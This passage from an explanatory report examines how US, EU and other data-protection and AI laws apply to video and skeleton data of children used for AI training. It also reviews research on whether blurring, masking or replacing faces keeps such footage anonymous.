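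COPPA can also apply in a classroom if pupils under 13 use a company's online service. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff guidance allows the school to consent in the parents' place, but only for the school's own educational use. A company that also wants the children's information for its own commercial purposes must get the parents' consent. The FTC had proposed adding detailed school provisions to the COPPA rule, but postponed them in 2025 because they might conflict with the Department of Education's planned changes to the FERPA regulations. For now, the staff guidance remains the main source on what a school can agree to.

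### Which state biometric laws reach gait?

State biometric laws protect both adults and children, and they can apply where federal laws do not. They differ on whether the way a person walks counts as biometric data. Companies asked the Federal Trade Commission to align its own definition with those in state laws, so it reviewed several of them but declined to do so.

| Law | What it names | A skeleton made from video |
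|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of hand or face geometry | Probably outside, if it contains only body joints |
| Texas, biometric identifier law | Much the same list as Illinois | Probably outside |
| Washington, 2017 biometric law | Fingerprints, voiceprints, eyes and "other unique biological patterns or characteristics" used to identify someone | Outside, because the law excludes data generated from video |
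| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Gait patterns or rhythms that contain identifying information, among others | Biometric if the business uses it, or intends to use it, to establish identity |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Gait patterns or rhythms that contain identifying information, among others | Inside if it identifies the child, alone or with other data |

Illinois has the best-known law because individuals can sue under it and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Before collecting a covered identifier, a company must give written notice and obtain a written release, which a parent can sign for a child. The law excludes ordinary photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face templates that companies made from them.

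Many pose-estimation programs mark the eyes, ears and nose, and some add dozens of points on the face or 21 on each hand. A claimant could call these points a scan of face or hand geometry, which the Illinois biometric privacy law covers. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law covers only data capable of identifying a person. That makes such a claim difficult for five rough points on a head, but still possible for a dense mesh of points. Developers who don't need the facial and hand points can avoid the argument by deleting them.

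Texas leaves enforcement of its biometric privacy law to the state attorney general. Since January 2026, the law has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop or train AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A company could therefore train software to judge how children move without the law applying, even if its data included face geometry.

California's definition of biometric information names gait, but covers only data used, or intended to be used, to identify someone. A business that analyses a child's walk only to look for delayed development therefore might not hold biometric information in the legal sense, whereas under COPPA it is enough that the data can be used for recognition. California also protects other personal information. A business large enough to fall under the Act must not knowingly sell the information of a child under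 13 without a parent's agreement, or of a 13-to-15-year-old without the teenager's own. This applies whether the business got the information from the child or from an adult, which closes part of the gap that COPPA leaves for film uploaded by parents.

### One clip, four holders

The table shows the differences using one example, a ten-second clip of a six-year-old girl walking down a corridor with her face visible. Each holder made or received the clip in a way typical of its work.

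| Holder and source of the clip | Main law | If it keeps only the skeleton | Using the clip to train AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital:** staff filmed her during treatment | HIPAA | Still protected until the hospital completes one of the two de-identification methods | Research generally needs a parent's authorisation or a board's waiver |
| **State school:** a teacher filmed her to assess her coordination | FERPA | Still protected unless the school reasonably concludes that nobody could identify her | Giving it to an outside developer needs a parent's written consent, unless an exception fits |
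| **App maker:** she recorded herself in an app for under-13s | COPPA | Protected if software can recognise her from it, or if the company combines it with a listed identifier | Own training needs disclosure and general parental consent; giving it to others for training needs separate consent |
| **Paid-data contractor:** her father filmed her and uploaded the clip for $50 | The contract, general consumer law and any state privacy law | Often only the contract | Whatever the father agreed to, within the limits of state law |

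The girl's face and walk are equally recognisable in all four copies, but the contractor, the holder most likely to want the clip for training, has the fewest obligations. If it told the father that it would anonymise the film and did not, the FTC could treat that as a deceptive practice. If it told him plainly that it would keep the film for ten years and sell it to any developer who paid, federal privacy law would give him little basis for a later complaint, so his best protection is to read the contract before accepting the $50.

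The school cannot simply sell the clip to the contractor, and the app maker would need the separate consent described above to do so. But HIPAA generally entitles the father to a copy of his daughter's medical records, including film that the hospital used in treating her. If he sells the hospital's clip to the contractor, HIPAA will not apply to the contractor's copy, even though the hospital had to protect the same images.

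## What do data-protection laws in Europe and other countries require?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost everyone who might hold a film of a child, including hospitals, schools, app makers and paid-data contractors. It applies whether the child or a parent supplied the recording. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A parent who films a child for the family album is exempt, but a laboratory that receives the clip is not. The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU and has since amended it.

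All of these duties depend on whether the data are personal.

### When are data about a child anonymous?

Film of a child's face is clearly personal data. For less obvious material, the GDPR's test is in recital 26, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the regulation. An organisation must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used", by itself or by another person, to identify someone directly or indirectly, including by singling one person out of a group. It must take into account the cost and time needed for identification, the technology available now and how it is developing. If no such means exist, the data are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to them.

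Removing names is therefore rarely enough, but identification does not have to be impossible for data to count as anonymous. EU courts disregard a method of identifying someone if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) discusses *OC v Commission*, in which an EU anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a Greek scientist without naming her. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was still identifiable because the release gave details that readers could look up, such as her nationality and her father's occupation. A children's dataset has the same weakness if it describes a child as a six-year-old twin from a small town who attended a particular clinic.

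### Who has to be unable to identify the child?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether data are still personal for the recipient if the laboratory that sent them replaced names with codes and kept the key. The Court of Justice addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name. Several authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. In its pleading to the Court, the EDPS (2025) pointed to the words "by the controller or by another person" in the equivalent recital. The controller is the organisation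 that decides why and how to use the data. Here it was the SRB, which could still identify every author.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court partly agreed with each side. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. The SRB still had to tell the authors about Deloitte. That duty arises when an organisation collects data, so the Court judged it from the perspective of the SRB, which could identify them.

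The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that this regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, so the ruling matters for companies and universities too.

To fall outside the law, a recipient must lack the key and also be unable to identify people by cross-checking the data against other information. *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, from datenschutz notizen, highlights the second condition. That condition matters more for a child's movements than for a bank shareholder's comments, because a skeleton sequence may itself be recognisable.

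### A skeleton file whose collector keeps the video

Suppose a laboratory in Lyon films 200 children walking for a minute each. It keeps the video and sends coded skeleton sequences to a university in Porto.

For Lyon, the skeletons are personal data. Destroying the list of names and codes would not change that while the laboratory still has the video, because staff could run the same pose-estimation program on it again and see which child produced the matching coordinates.

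Whether the skeletons are personal data in Porto depends on what else Porto can obtain. If Lyon is not allowed to hand over the video and Porto has no practical way to get it, the existence of the video does not make the skeletons personal data in Porto. The university must also check the file for other clues, such as birth dates, filming dates or a rare diagnosis, and consider whether it could recognise a child by comparing the skeleton with other film. A later section examines the evidence on how well such comparisons work on children. If Porto has no other recordings of these children and no realistic way to find any, it has a good argument that the data are anonymous in its hands.

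The same file would probably be personal data for a company that runs cameras in Lyon's schools, because the company may hold film that identifies the same children by name. Publication is the hardest case, because the laboratory would have to consider everyone who might download the skeletons from a public website, including that company. Porto would face the same problem if it passed the file on.

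A contract that forbids re-identification helps Porto's argument, although Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* argues that such a ban counts only if it is enforceable. A promise from a named university, backed by audits and penalties, helps much more than a tick-box on a download page.

When Lyon films the children, it must tell the parents about the planned transfer and include Porto in the notice, even if Porto will receive only anonymous data. Both institutions should also repeat the assessment from time to time, because recognition software keeps improving.

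### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published new guidance on anonymisation in March 2025. The ICO uses the same "reasonably likely" standard and also accepts that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. To apply this standard in practice, it suggests imagining a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data.

This intruder is reasonably competent but starts with no prior knowledge of the people in the data. They can search the internet, use libraries and public records, and question people who might know more. The basic version of the test does not assume that they have specialist skills such as hacking, or that they would commit burglary. If this person would probably succeed in identifying someone, the data are not anonymous.

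A project can run the test in practice by asking a colleague who has never met the children to spend a few days trying to name one from the files, using school websites, sports clubs' videos and public social-media accounts. If the colleague succeeded, that would show the files are not anonymous. Failure would be much weaker evidence that they are, since another intruder might succeed.

The ICO's basic intruder test suits documents better than movement data. It assumes a stranger with no machine-learning skills. Matching two skeleton sequences may take some of those skills, although free programs now automate much of the matching. The people most likely to recognise a child are those who already know the child, such as a teacher who has watched the same pupil cross the playground every day for a year. Projects should therefore also test for a skilled attacker and for someone who knows the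 child.

### Is a trained model personal data?

A finished model can fall under the GDPR even if it contains only numerical weights. Under Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the national regulators, adopted in December 2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. The developer has to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used and keep records showing how it tested the model.

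A small network that outputs a label such as "hop" or "long jump" has a fairly good chance of passing, because it doesn't output coordinates or pictures. Its developer should still test whether someone holding a recording of a child could work out that the child was in the training data. A model that generates realistic skeleton sequences needs more scrutiny, since it might reproduce a real child's movements almost exactly.

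The Opinion also considers models whose developers broke the law during training. Regulators can fine the developer and order it to delete the unlawfully used data or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has obtained similar orders. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not govern its later operation, and in the Board's view the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful. Parents could still complain under the GDPR about the training, but not about what the model does afterwards.

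### Consent to research and consent as a legal ground

If the data are personal, the project needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, and three are realistic here. The family can consent. A university or public hospital can rely on a public-interest task that the law assigns it. A company can rely on its legitimate interests, unless the interests of the person whose data it uses outweigh them. Under the regulation, this exception is particularly likely to matter when that person is a child.

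Consent is therefore only one possible legal ground for handling the data, which surprises many researchers because they always ask parents to sign a form. That signature usually gives permission for the child to take part, which research ethics and some national laws require. The EDPB warned against confusing the two kinds of consent in a 2019 opinion on drug trials, and the difference matters when a parent changes her mind.

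If a mother withdraws her daughter from a study two years after the filming, the laboratory's duties depend on its legal ground for using the data. If it relied on consent, it must stop using the girl's data from then on and will normally have to delete them, although its earlier work stays lawful. It cannot claim afterwards that it had another ground all along. If it relied on its public task, withdrawal ends the girl's part in the study, but the laboratory may still have a lawful basis for keeping the film. The mother can object, and the laboratory must then stop using the data unless it needs them for a task in the public interest.

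Consent gives families more control, but it is valid only if people give it freely, and a parent whose child is a patient at the hospital that is asking may not feel free to refuse. Under recital 32 of the GDPR, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, so an opt-out letter cannot produce it. A university that relies on its public task as its legal basis instead should say so on the form and explain what withdrawal will and will not achieve. It can also voluntarily promise to delete the data if a family withdraws, which would remove most of the practical difference between the two bases for the family.

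### Why Article 8's age limits do not apply in a laboratory

Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age from which children can consent for themselves to the use of their data by "information society services" offered directly to them, such as social networks, games and other apps. It applies only when consent is the legal ground. The default age is 16, and countries may set it as low as 13. Germany kept 16, while Belgium and the UK chose 13. Researchers sometimes misread these figures as a general age of consent to data use.

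The limit exists because an online service deals with a child at a distance, often without any adult present. Filming in a laboratory or classroom is not an online service, so each country's own law on parental authority and children's capacity decides who can consent to it. A 14-year-old in Belgium can agree to an app's use of her running videos, but that does not mean she can enrol herself in a university's gait study.

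Children also keep their rights after they grow up. Under Recital 65, the right to erasure is particularly important when someone consented as a child without fully understanding the risks, and that person can still use the right as an adult. This applies most clearly to posted videos and app recordings. The recital does not mention people whose parents consented for them when they were babies, but their case for deletion is, if anything, stronger.

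### Health data and the two steps to biometric data

Article 9 prohibits the use of certain sensitive kinds of data, including health data and some biometric data, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The project needs one of these exceptions in addition to its legal ground.

Health data include anything that reveals a person's physical or mental condition, and the Court of Justice includes information from which someone could infer that condition. A general movements assessment of a baby is clearly health data. A low score on a developmental test probably is too, at least when a clinic recorded it. Even an unlabelled skeleton sequence can be health data if everyone in the collection was at high risk of cerebral palsy. The usual exceptions to the ban on processing health data are explicit consent and scientific research under an EU or national law that includes safeguards. For example,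 Germany's federal data-protection act permits research on health data without consent if the research interest substantially outweighs the person's interests.

Movement data must meet two conditions to be covered as biometric data by Article 9 of the GDPR. First, they must fit the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which requires that they result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. A skeleton sequence comes from technical processing, and gait is a behavioural characteristic, so a skeleton sequence of a recognisable walk can fit the definition. Second, an organisation must use the data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

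Whether Article 9's biometric rule applies depends on the purpose for which data is used. The rule does not apply to a laboratory that trains software to detect delayed walking and does not try to recognise anyone, although its skeleton data may still be personal data and health data. If another laboratory uses the same files to recognise returning children at the door, the rule applies. This is narrower than the children's online privacy rule in the United States, which covers data that can be used for recognition, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

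To check whether its skeleton data is anonymous, a team may train a recognition system and try to match the children. This test uses the data to identify them, so it may need an Article 9 exception that the main project did not. The team should plan the test before filming and mention it in the information for parents.

### Informing parents and assessing the risk

Article 13 lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects data from them. The list includes the organisation's identity, each purpose and its legal ground, the recipients or kinds of recipient, any transfer outside the EU, the storage period or how the organisation will set it, and the right to complain to a regulator. A European form should therefore cover recipients and storage, which the form in Washington left open. Information meant for a child must be in language a child can understand.

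When researchers obtain film that others recorded, Article 14 of the GDPR requires them to inform the people in it, normally within a month. They need not do so if it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but they must then protect people in other ways, for instance by publishing a notice. An EU laboratory could hardly claim this exemption for a collection as small as ChildPlay, but it might for one the size of LAION-5B.

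A project that is likely to create a high risk must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. EU regulators list nine warning signs and say that a project with two of them usually needs an assessment. Filming toddlers to train diagnostic software involves at least three: vulnerable people, sensitive data and new technology.

The assessment must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For a movement dataset, one of the most useful questions to consider is whether the team needs to keep the video after extracting the skeletons. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the team must consult the regulator before processing begins.

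### What changes when the work is research?

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research, provided that the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89. They must use no more personal data than they need, pseudonymise where that is compatible with the research, and anonymise if they can still achieve their purpose that way. In return, they can do some things that others cannot:

- reuse data collected for another purpose, such as film a hospital made for treatment, without the reuse counting as incompatible with the original purpose;
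- keep data for longer than the original purpose required;
- refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

National laws can also limit the rights to see, correct and restrict the use of data. None of this creates a legal ground or an Article 9 exception, so a hospital reusing clinical film still needs both.

The refusal to erase a child's data is the hardest for families to accept, and laboratories should not refuse automatically. Removing one child from a set of 399 rarely ruins a study. Removal could matter more if the child is one of eight used to test the software, or if other scientists need the complete data to check a published result.

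A laboratory that can no longer tell which record belongs to which child does not have to collect or keep extra information just to answer requests. But if the family supplies something that identifies the record, such as the date and time of the session, the child's rights apply again, even if the laboratory has destroyed its list of names.

The regulation's recitals describe scientific research broadly and include privately funded work, but its binding articles do not define it. A company that uses children's clips to improve its running app would struggle to call this scientific research if it had no research question, method or ethical review. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. The Act also lets people consent to an area of research when researchers cannot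 yet specify every purpose, provided that this fits recognised ethical standards. British companies therefore have a firmer basis for treating product development as research, although they must still apply safeguards.

### What does the AI Act add?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It does not replace the GDPR, create a right to film children or require parents' consent for a training set. It excludes systems built solely for scientific research, so a university's experimental classifier may fall outside it until someone uses the software for other purposes.

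Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building or expanding facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. It also bans using AI in schools or workplaces to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require biometric data to allow unique identification, so posture and movement can count even if they identify nobody. Software that used skeleton data to judge whether pupils were bored would probably be illegal in an EU classroom.

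Other uses are "high-risk", so developers may sell the system but must meet strict requirements. This group includes software that decides a pupil's level of education, evaluates learning or evaluates workers' performance. A classroom tool like the one planned in Washington would probably fall under these rules if a European nursery used it to assess its teachers. A program that screens babies for cerebral palsy can also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.

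Article 10 requires the training data for these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. A developer who buys skeleton data from a contractor would therefore have to ask what the parents were told the film was for. The requirement for representative data also gives developers a reason to film more children, because data from adults alone would have trouble meeting it.

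On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk duties, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The start date would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A provisional agreement does not change the law, so developers should rely on the later dates only if the formally adopted text includes them.

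### Will the definition of personal data change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would have specified in the GDPR that information does not become personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. Supporters could point to *EDPS v SRB*, in which the court also considered the recipient's position. But the amendment would have turned a judgment that depends heavily on circumstances into a general rule, and a data contractor might have cited it to treat every coded skeleton as outside the GDPR.

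EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went against the Court's case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". IAPP's *EU member states’ leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal* reports that they also wanted the definition to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the member states' working text had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms by late May, including this one.

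On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position in the Council of the EU. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Talks on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. The existing definition therefore still applies in December 2026, and the Court's judgment governs how to interpret it.

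Two other parts of the package could still affect children's datasets. The Council's text would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ["More AI training, less data protection"]). The package would also give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU law defines the term in its binding provisions and that other laws may copy the new definition. A broad definition would let more companies use the research provisions described above.

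### India, China, Brazil and Australia

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. It requires a parent's verifiable consent before an organisation uses a child's data, and it bans tracking or behavioural monitoring of children. Read literally, the ban could cover film collected to train behaviour-recognition software. Schools and clinics have exemptions for teaching, safety and health care, but these would not cover building a commercial model. Research is exempt if it meets set standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. Most of these duties do not take effect until May 2027, under the timetable published in November 2025.

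China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. To process it, an organisation needs a parent's consent, special rules for handling the data, a specific and necessary purpose, and an impact assessment. A skeleton sequence of an identifiable ten-year-old is therefore sensitive whether or not it counts as biometric. The law exempts anonymised information, which it defines as information that cannot identify a specific person and cannot be restored. A laboratory that still has the original video would struggle to argue that its skeletons meet that definition.

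Brazil's general data-protection law, the LGPD, requires any use of data about children and adolescents to be in their best interests. For children under 12, it calls for specific, prominent consent from at least one parent. The national regulator decided in 2023 that organisations may also use the law's other legal grounds if the child's best interests come first, so parental consent is not always necessary. Non-profit research bodies can use sensitive data without consent when their research needs it, and must anonymise the data where possible. Since March 2026, a separate law on children's online safety has added duties for apps and other digital services that children are likely to use.

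Australia's Privacy Act sets no fixed age of consent, but a new Children's Online Privacy Code will set one for the services it covers. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), must register the Code by 10 December 2026, according to the OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code*. Ashurst's *The kids are online* notes that the start date for the Code's duties was still unknown during the consultation. The exposure draft, the OAIC's *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), covers online services that children are likely to use and those mainly concerned with children's activities, such as apps that track early development and internet-connected baby monitors. It does not cover health services in the second group, or filming in a laboratory. A parent would have to consent for a child under 15, and a service would sometimes need the child's assent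 as well. Silence would not count as consent, nor would agreement to undefined future purposes. Consent would last for at most 12 months, so a company wanting to use clips for ten years would have to ask at least ten times. Families could also require a service to destroy a child's information, with some exceptions, but the draft's section on destruction does not mention models trained on that information. A wider reform of the Privacy Act, also still in draft, would add a right to erasure on large digital platforms. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) invited comments on it until 18 September.

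## Does blurring a child's face make a video anonymous?

Blurring a child's face rarely makes a video anonymous. It stops most strangers from recognising her at a glance, but a classmate may still recognise her coat, and software may be able to match her build or walk to another recording. Laboratories can alter the video much more heavily. Changing more of the picture generally makes the child harder to identify, but it also increases the risk of losing the information they filmed her to collect.

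| Alteration | What the software does | What stays in the film |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring or pixelation | Averages neighbouring pixels of the face | Traces of the face, and everything around it |
| Masking | Covers the face with a solid shape | Everything outside the shape |
| Face replacement | Generates a different face in the same pose | Clothing, body, room and movement |
| Silhouette | Shows only the outline of the body | Body shape and movement |
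| Artificial body | Transfers the child's movements to a computer-generated figure | Movement, and sometimes the room |

Depth video records distance instead of colour at each pixel, and the result is close to a silhouette. *Preterm infants' pose estimation with spatio-temporal features* (2020) used depth videos of 16 preterm babies to protect their privacy. Depth video requires a special camera, whereas blurring works on video that a laboratory already has.

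### How Marschik and colleagues blurred infants' faces

Marschik and colleagues tested whether blurring would spoil film for the general movements assessment. Their program processes each frame as follows:

1. OpenPose locates the eyes, nose and ears, and gives each keypoint a reliability score between 0 and 1.
2. The program places the centre of an ellipse at the average horizontal position of all five keypoints and the average vertical position of the eyes and nose.
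3. If the average reliability of the eyes and nose is 0.35 or lower, the program uses the centre from the previous frame.
4. To stop the ellipse from jerking about, the program averages the new centre with the previous one: c(f) = 0.5 × c(f − 1) + 0.5 × c(f), where f is the frame number.
5. It blurs an area 150 pixels wide and 68 pixels high, replacing each pixel with the average of the small square around it.
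6. It adds random noise to the blurred pixels to make the face harder to reconstruct.

The ellipse covers the eyes and nose and deliberately leaves the mouth visible. Smoothing also makes the ellipse lag behind sudden movements. If a baby's head jumps 40 pixels and stays there, the ellipse has moved 20 pixels after one frame, 30 after two and 35 after three. At 50 frames per second the delay is tiny, but someone who pauses the film may find an eye uncovered. The problem is worse when detection fails for longer, because the ellipse stays still while the baby turns away from it.

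### Could experts still assess the movements?

Two experienced assessors had already labelled 2,800 five-second clips of the 51 infants with their faces visible. They marked each clip as showing fidgety movements, not showing them, or not assessable, for example because the baby was crying or drowsy. Eight months later they rated 840 of the clips again with the faces blurred, in three batches of 280.

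Marschik and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two sets of labels match on 95 of 100 clips, and chance would produce 50 matches. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

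The assessors' ratings of the blurred clips agreed with their own earlier ratings at kappa 0.95 and 0.91. When they had re-rated 280 clips with the faces visible, the figures were 0.95 and 0.85, so blurring did not make them less consistent. They did seem to need practice, because their agreement with each other fell from 0.97 on the original clips to 0.78 in the first blurred batch, then rose to 0.89 and 0.99 without any feedback.

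These kappa values cover only the choice between "present" and "absent". Blurring probably did more damage to the judgement of whether a clip was assessable at all. One assessor marked 249 of the 840 clips as not assessable when the faces were visible, but only 123 of those 249 when the faces were blurred. The assessor rated the other 126, although the baby may have been crying in some of them. Ordinary inconsistency may explain part of this change. Marschik and colleagues accept that a blurred face makes the baby's state hard to judge, and recommend removing unsuitable clips before sharing the film.

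All 51 infants were developing typically, so the test included none of the children the assessment is meant to identify. The clips without fidgety movements presumably show babies too young to make them.

### Does the classifier need the head?

Marschik and colleagues also trained neural networks to detect fidgety movements in 1,784 clips on which both assessors had agreed. Some networks used all 21 keypoints, and others used only the 16 below the head. The best small network was 85.0% accurate without the head keypoints and 86.9% with them. A larger network was 87.2% accurate without them and 88.2% with them. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.088 and p = 0.637).

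That does not prove that the networks perform equally well. Each average came from only five test sets, too few to detect a small loss reliably. To demonstrate equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they could accept, perhaps one percentage point, and then show that the true loss was very unlikely to exceed it. The detailed results suggest a small real loss, because the version with head keypoints was more accurate in all six sizes of the simpler network. The preprint of *Open video data sharing in developmental and behavioural science* (Marschik, Kulvicius and colleagues, 2022) says that the method "works equally well" without facial features, but the published version acknowledges a slight drop. Losing one or two points may be acceptable in exchange for hiding a face, but a laboratory should acknowledge the loss.

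The comparison was also easier than real use would be. The researchers extracted every keypoint from the original film and simulated blurring by leaving out the head keypoints. A laboratory that receives only the blurred film would have to run pose estimation on it, and the blurring can also shift the keypoints estimated for the rest of the body.

The experiment measured how useful the blurred clips were, but nobody tried to identify the infants from them, so it did not test privacy. Marschik and colleagues call the result pseudonymisation, and note that where such a method exists, a way to re-identify people may exist too. They do not share the original film.

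### The St Louis study: missed faces and shifted joints

In *SecurePose*, Bajpai and Aravamuthan (2026) tried to hide faces in video without spoiling measurements of movement. Their patients, at a children's hospital in St Louis, were aged 10 to 20 and had cerebral palsy but could walk independently. The test used only the 116 of 180 eligible patients whose videos showed the whole body. Clinic staff had used a handheld iPad to film each patient walking about 15 feet down a corridor.

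The SecurePose program extracts keypoints before blurring. To test the reverse order, Bajpai and Aravamuthan ran OpenPose on film with the faces already blurred. At a resolution of 640 × 360 pixels, keypoints on the head moved by an average of 14 to 17 pixels, those at the shoulders and upper chest by 7 or 8, and the others by 3 to 5. OpenPose sometimes confused left with right or assigned one person's joints to somebody else. For a study of walking, swapped legs could be a more serious error than a knee four pixels out of place. Laboratories that plan to share blurred film should therefore extract the keypoints first, and decide separately whether to share them.

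SecurePose uses the body to find the face. It centres the blur on the head keypoints and sets its length to a third of the distance from neck to pelvis, so the blur grows as the patient approaches the camera. Six ordinary face detectors found between 28% and 59% of the faces in the footage, while SecurePose found 99.0%. Many of the patients wore masks or had clothing over parts of the body, which made detection harder.

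A 1% failure rate still matters in video because one clear frame can be enough to recognise a child. If each of the film's 19,753 frames showed one face, SecurePose would have missed about 198, or nearly two per patient. The 99% can also include faces that were only partly blurred. Bajpai and Aravamuthan counted a success when the area shared by the software's region and the hand-marked face was at least half of the total area covered by the two, so a region that covered exactly half a face and nothing else would pass.

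For this reason the program lets a person check and correct the result. Checking took about 25 seconds per video and brought detection to 100% by the study's measure. Blurring and checking all 116 videos took 83 minutes, compared with 930 minutes for blurring by hand. A checker needs to look for mistakes like the one shown in an earlier version of the paper, Bajpai and Aravamuthan (2024), where SecurePose had left a face visible in a reflection. As in the infant study, the researchers did not test whether anyone could identify the patients afterwards.

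### Can software undo a blur?

Blurring a face mixes its pixels together without removing all the information in them, so software can learn to reverse the blur at least partly. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) tested 15 ways of altering photographs of celebrities. They trained a neural network on clear and altered pictures of 4,500 people, used it to restore altered pictures of 300 others, and then ran face recognition on the results. Eleven of the 15 alterations were at least partly reversible, including blurring, pixelation, added noise and a black bar over the eyes.

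This resembles an attack by an adaptive attacker, someone who knows which anonymisation a laboratory used and trains a recognition system on data altered in the same way. Todt and colleagues' attacker restores the face before trying to recognise it. The attacker only needs to be able to apply the alteration to other pictures, not to know how it works. That would be easy with Marschik and colleagues' method, because their blurring program is public. The noise they add may give some protection, but Todt and colleagues did not test noise and blurring together.

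Replacing the face protected identity much better. After attempts to restore the original faces, recognition accuracy never exceeded 15%, although random guessing among 300 people would be right only 0.3% of the time. *NullFace* (2025) describes a newer replacement method and reports re-identification in about 0.1% of cases, or 0.31–0.35% after an attempt to reverse the change.

A solid mask may still be safer than a replacement face. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) summarises a comparison in which masking the face gave the strongest privacy, while faces generated by the replacement program DeepPrivacy2 carried 22 times the re-identification risk of random retrieval. That risk can still be small if random retrieval is very unlikely to identify someone. Other replacement methods are reversible by design. The one in *Secure and reversible face anonymization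 with diffusion models* (2025) can recover the original face well enough for recognition software to identify the person, so a laboratory that used it would have pseudonymised the film at best.

These tests used still photographs, mostly of adults. Recognition software may do worse on babies, whose faces change quickly, but a video gives an attacker hundreds of views of the same face. If a project does not need the face, it should cover all of it with a solid mask, since a blur adds little except a more natural appearance.

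### What a hidden face leaves visible

Even completely masking a face leaves the rest of the picture visible. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) used software to match pictures of the same pedestrians from different cameras, in places such as a university campus and an airport. On average, the software's first choice was the right person 66.7% of the time before the faces were blurred and 65.5% afterwards. Retraining it on blurred pictures raised this to 66.3%.

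Dietlmeier and colleagues welcome this result because researchers who develop such software could release blurred datasets that remain useful. They call those datasets safely anonymised, which is doubtful when software can still pick out the same person in two thirds of cases. The match does not supply a name, and it probably depends heavily on people wearing the same clothes in both pictures. But a preschool's captioned photograph from the day of filming could show a child in those clothes and give the child's name.

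Replacing the face, like blurring it, leaves a body that software can still recognise. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) scores recognition software out of 100 on how highly it ranks other recordings of the same person. When only the face was replaced, a face-recognition program's score fell from 19.2 to 7.5, but a whole-body recognition program's score fell only from 18.8 to 18.0. Replacing the whole body reduced the whole-body program's score to 5.6. The paper does not report separate results for children.

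Blurring the face also leaves in many details that HIPAA's checklist can require a hospital to remove, such as a birthmark, a spoken name or the filming date in the file's metadata. Height and build remain visible, and a leg brace or a nursery's mural may let someone who knows the child recognise them. Phone videos often store the place of recording, and a filename may contain a patient number. SecurePose can remove the sound, but only if the user chooses that option.

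SecurePose also lets users link a video to files such as clinic notes and demographic data, and share them with the blurred video. This is useful for research, but an unedited clinic note could contain the child's name.

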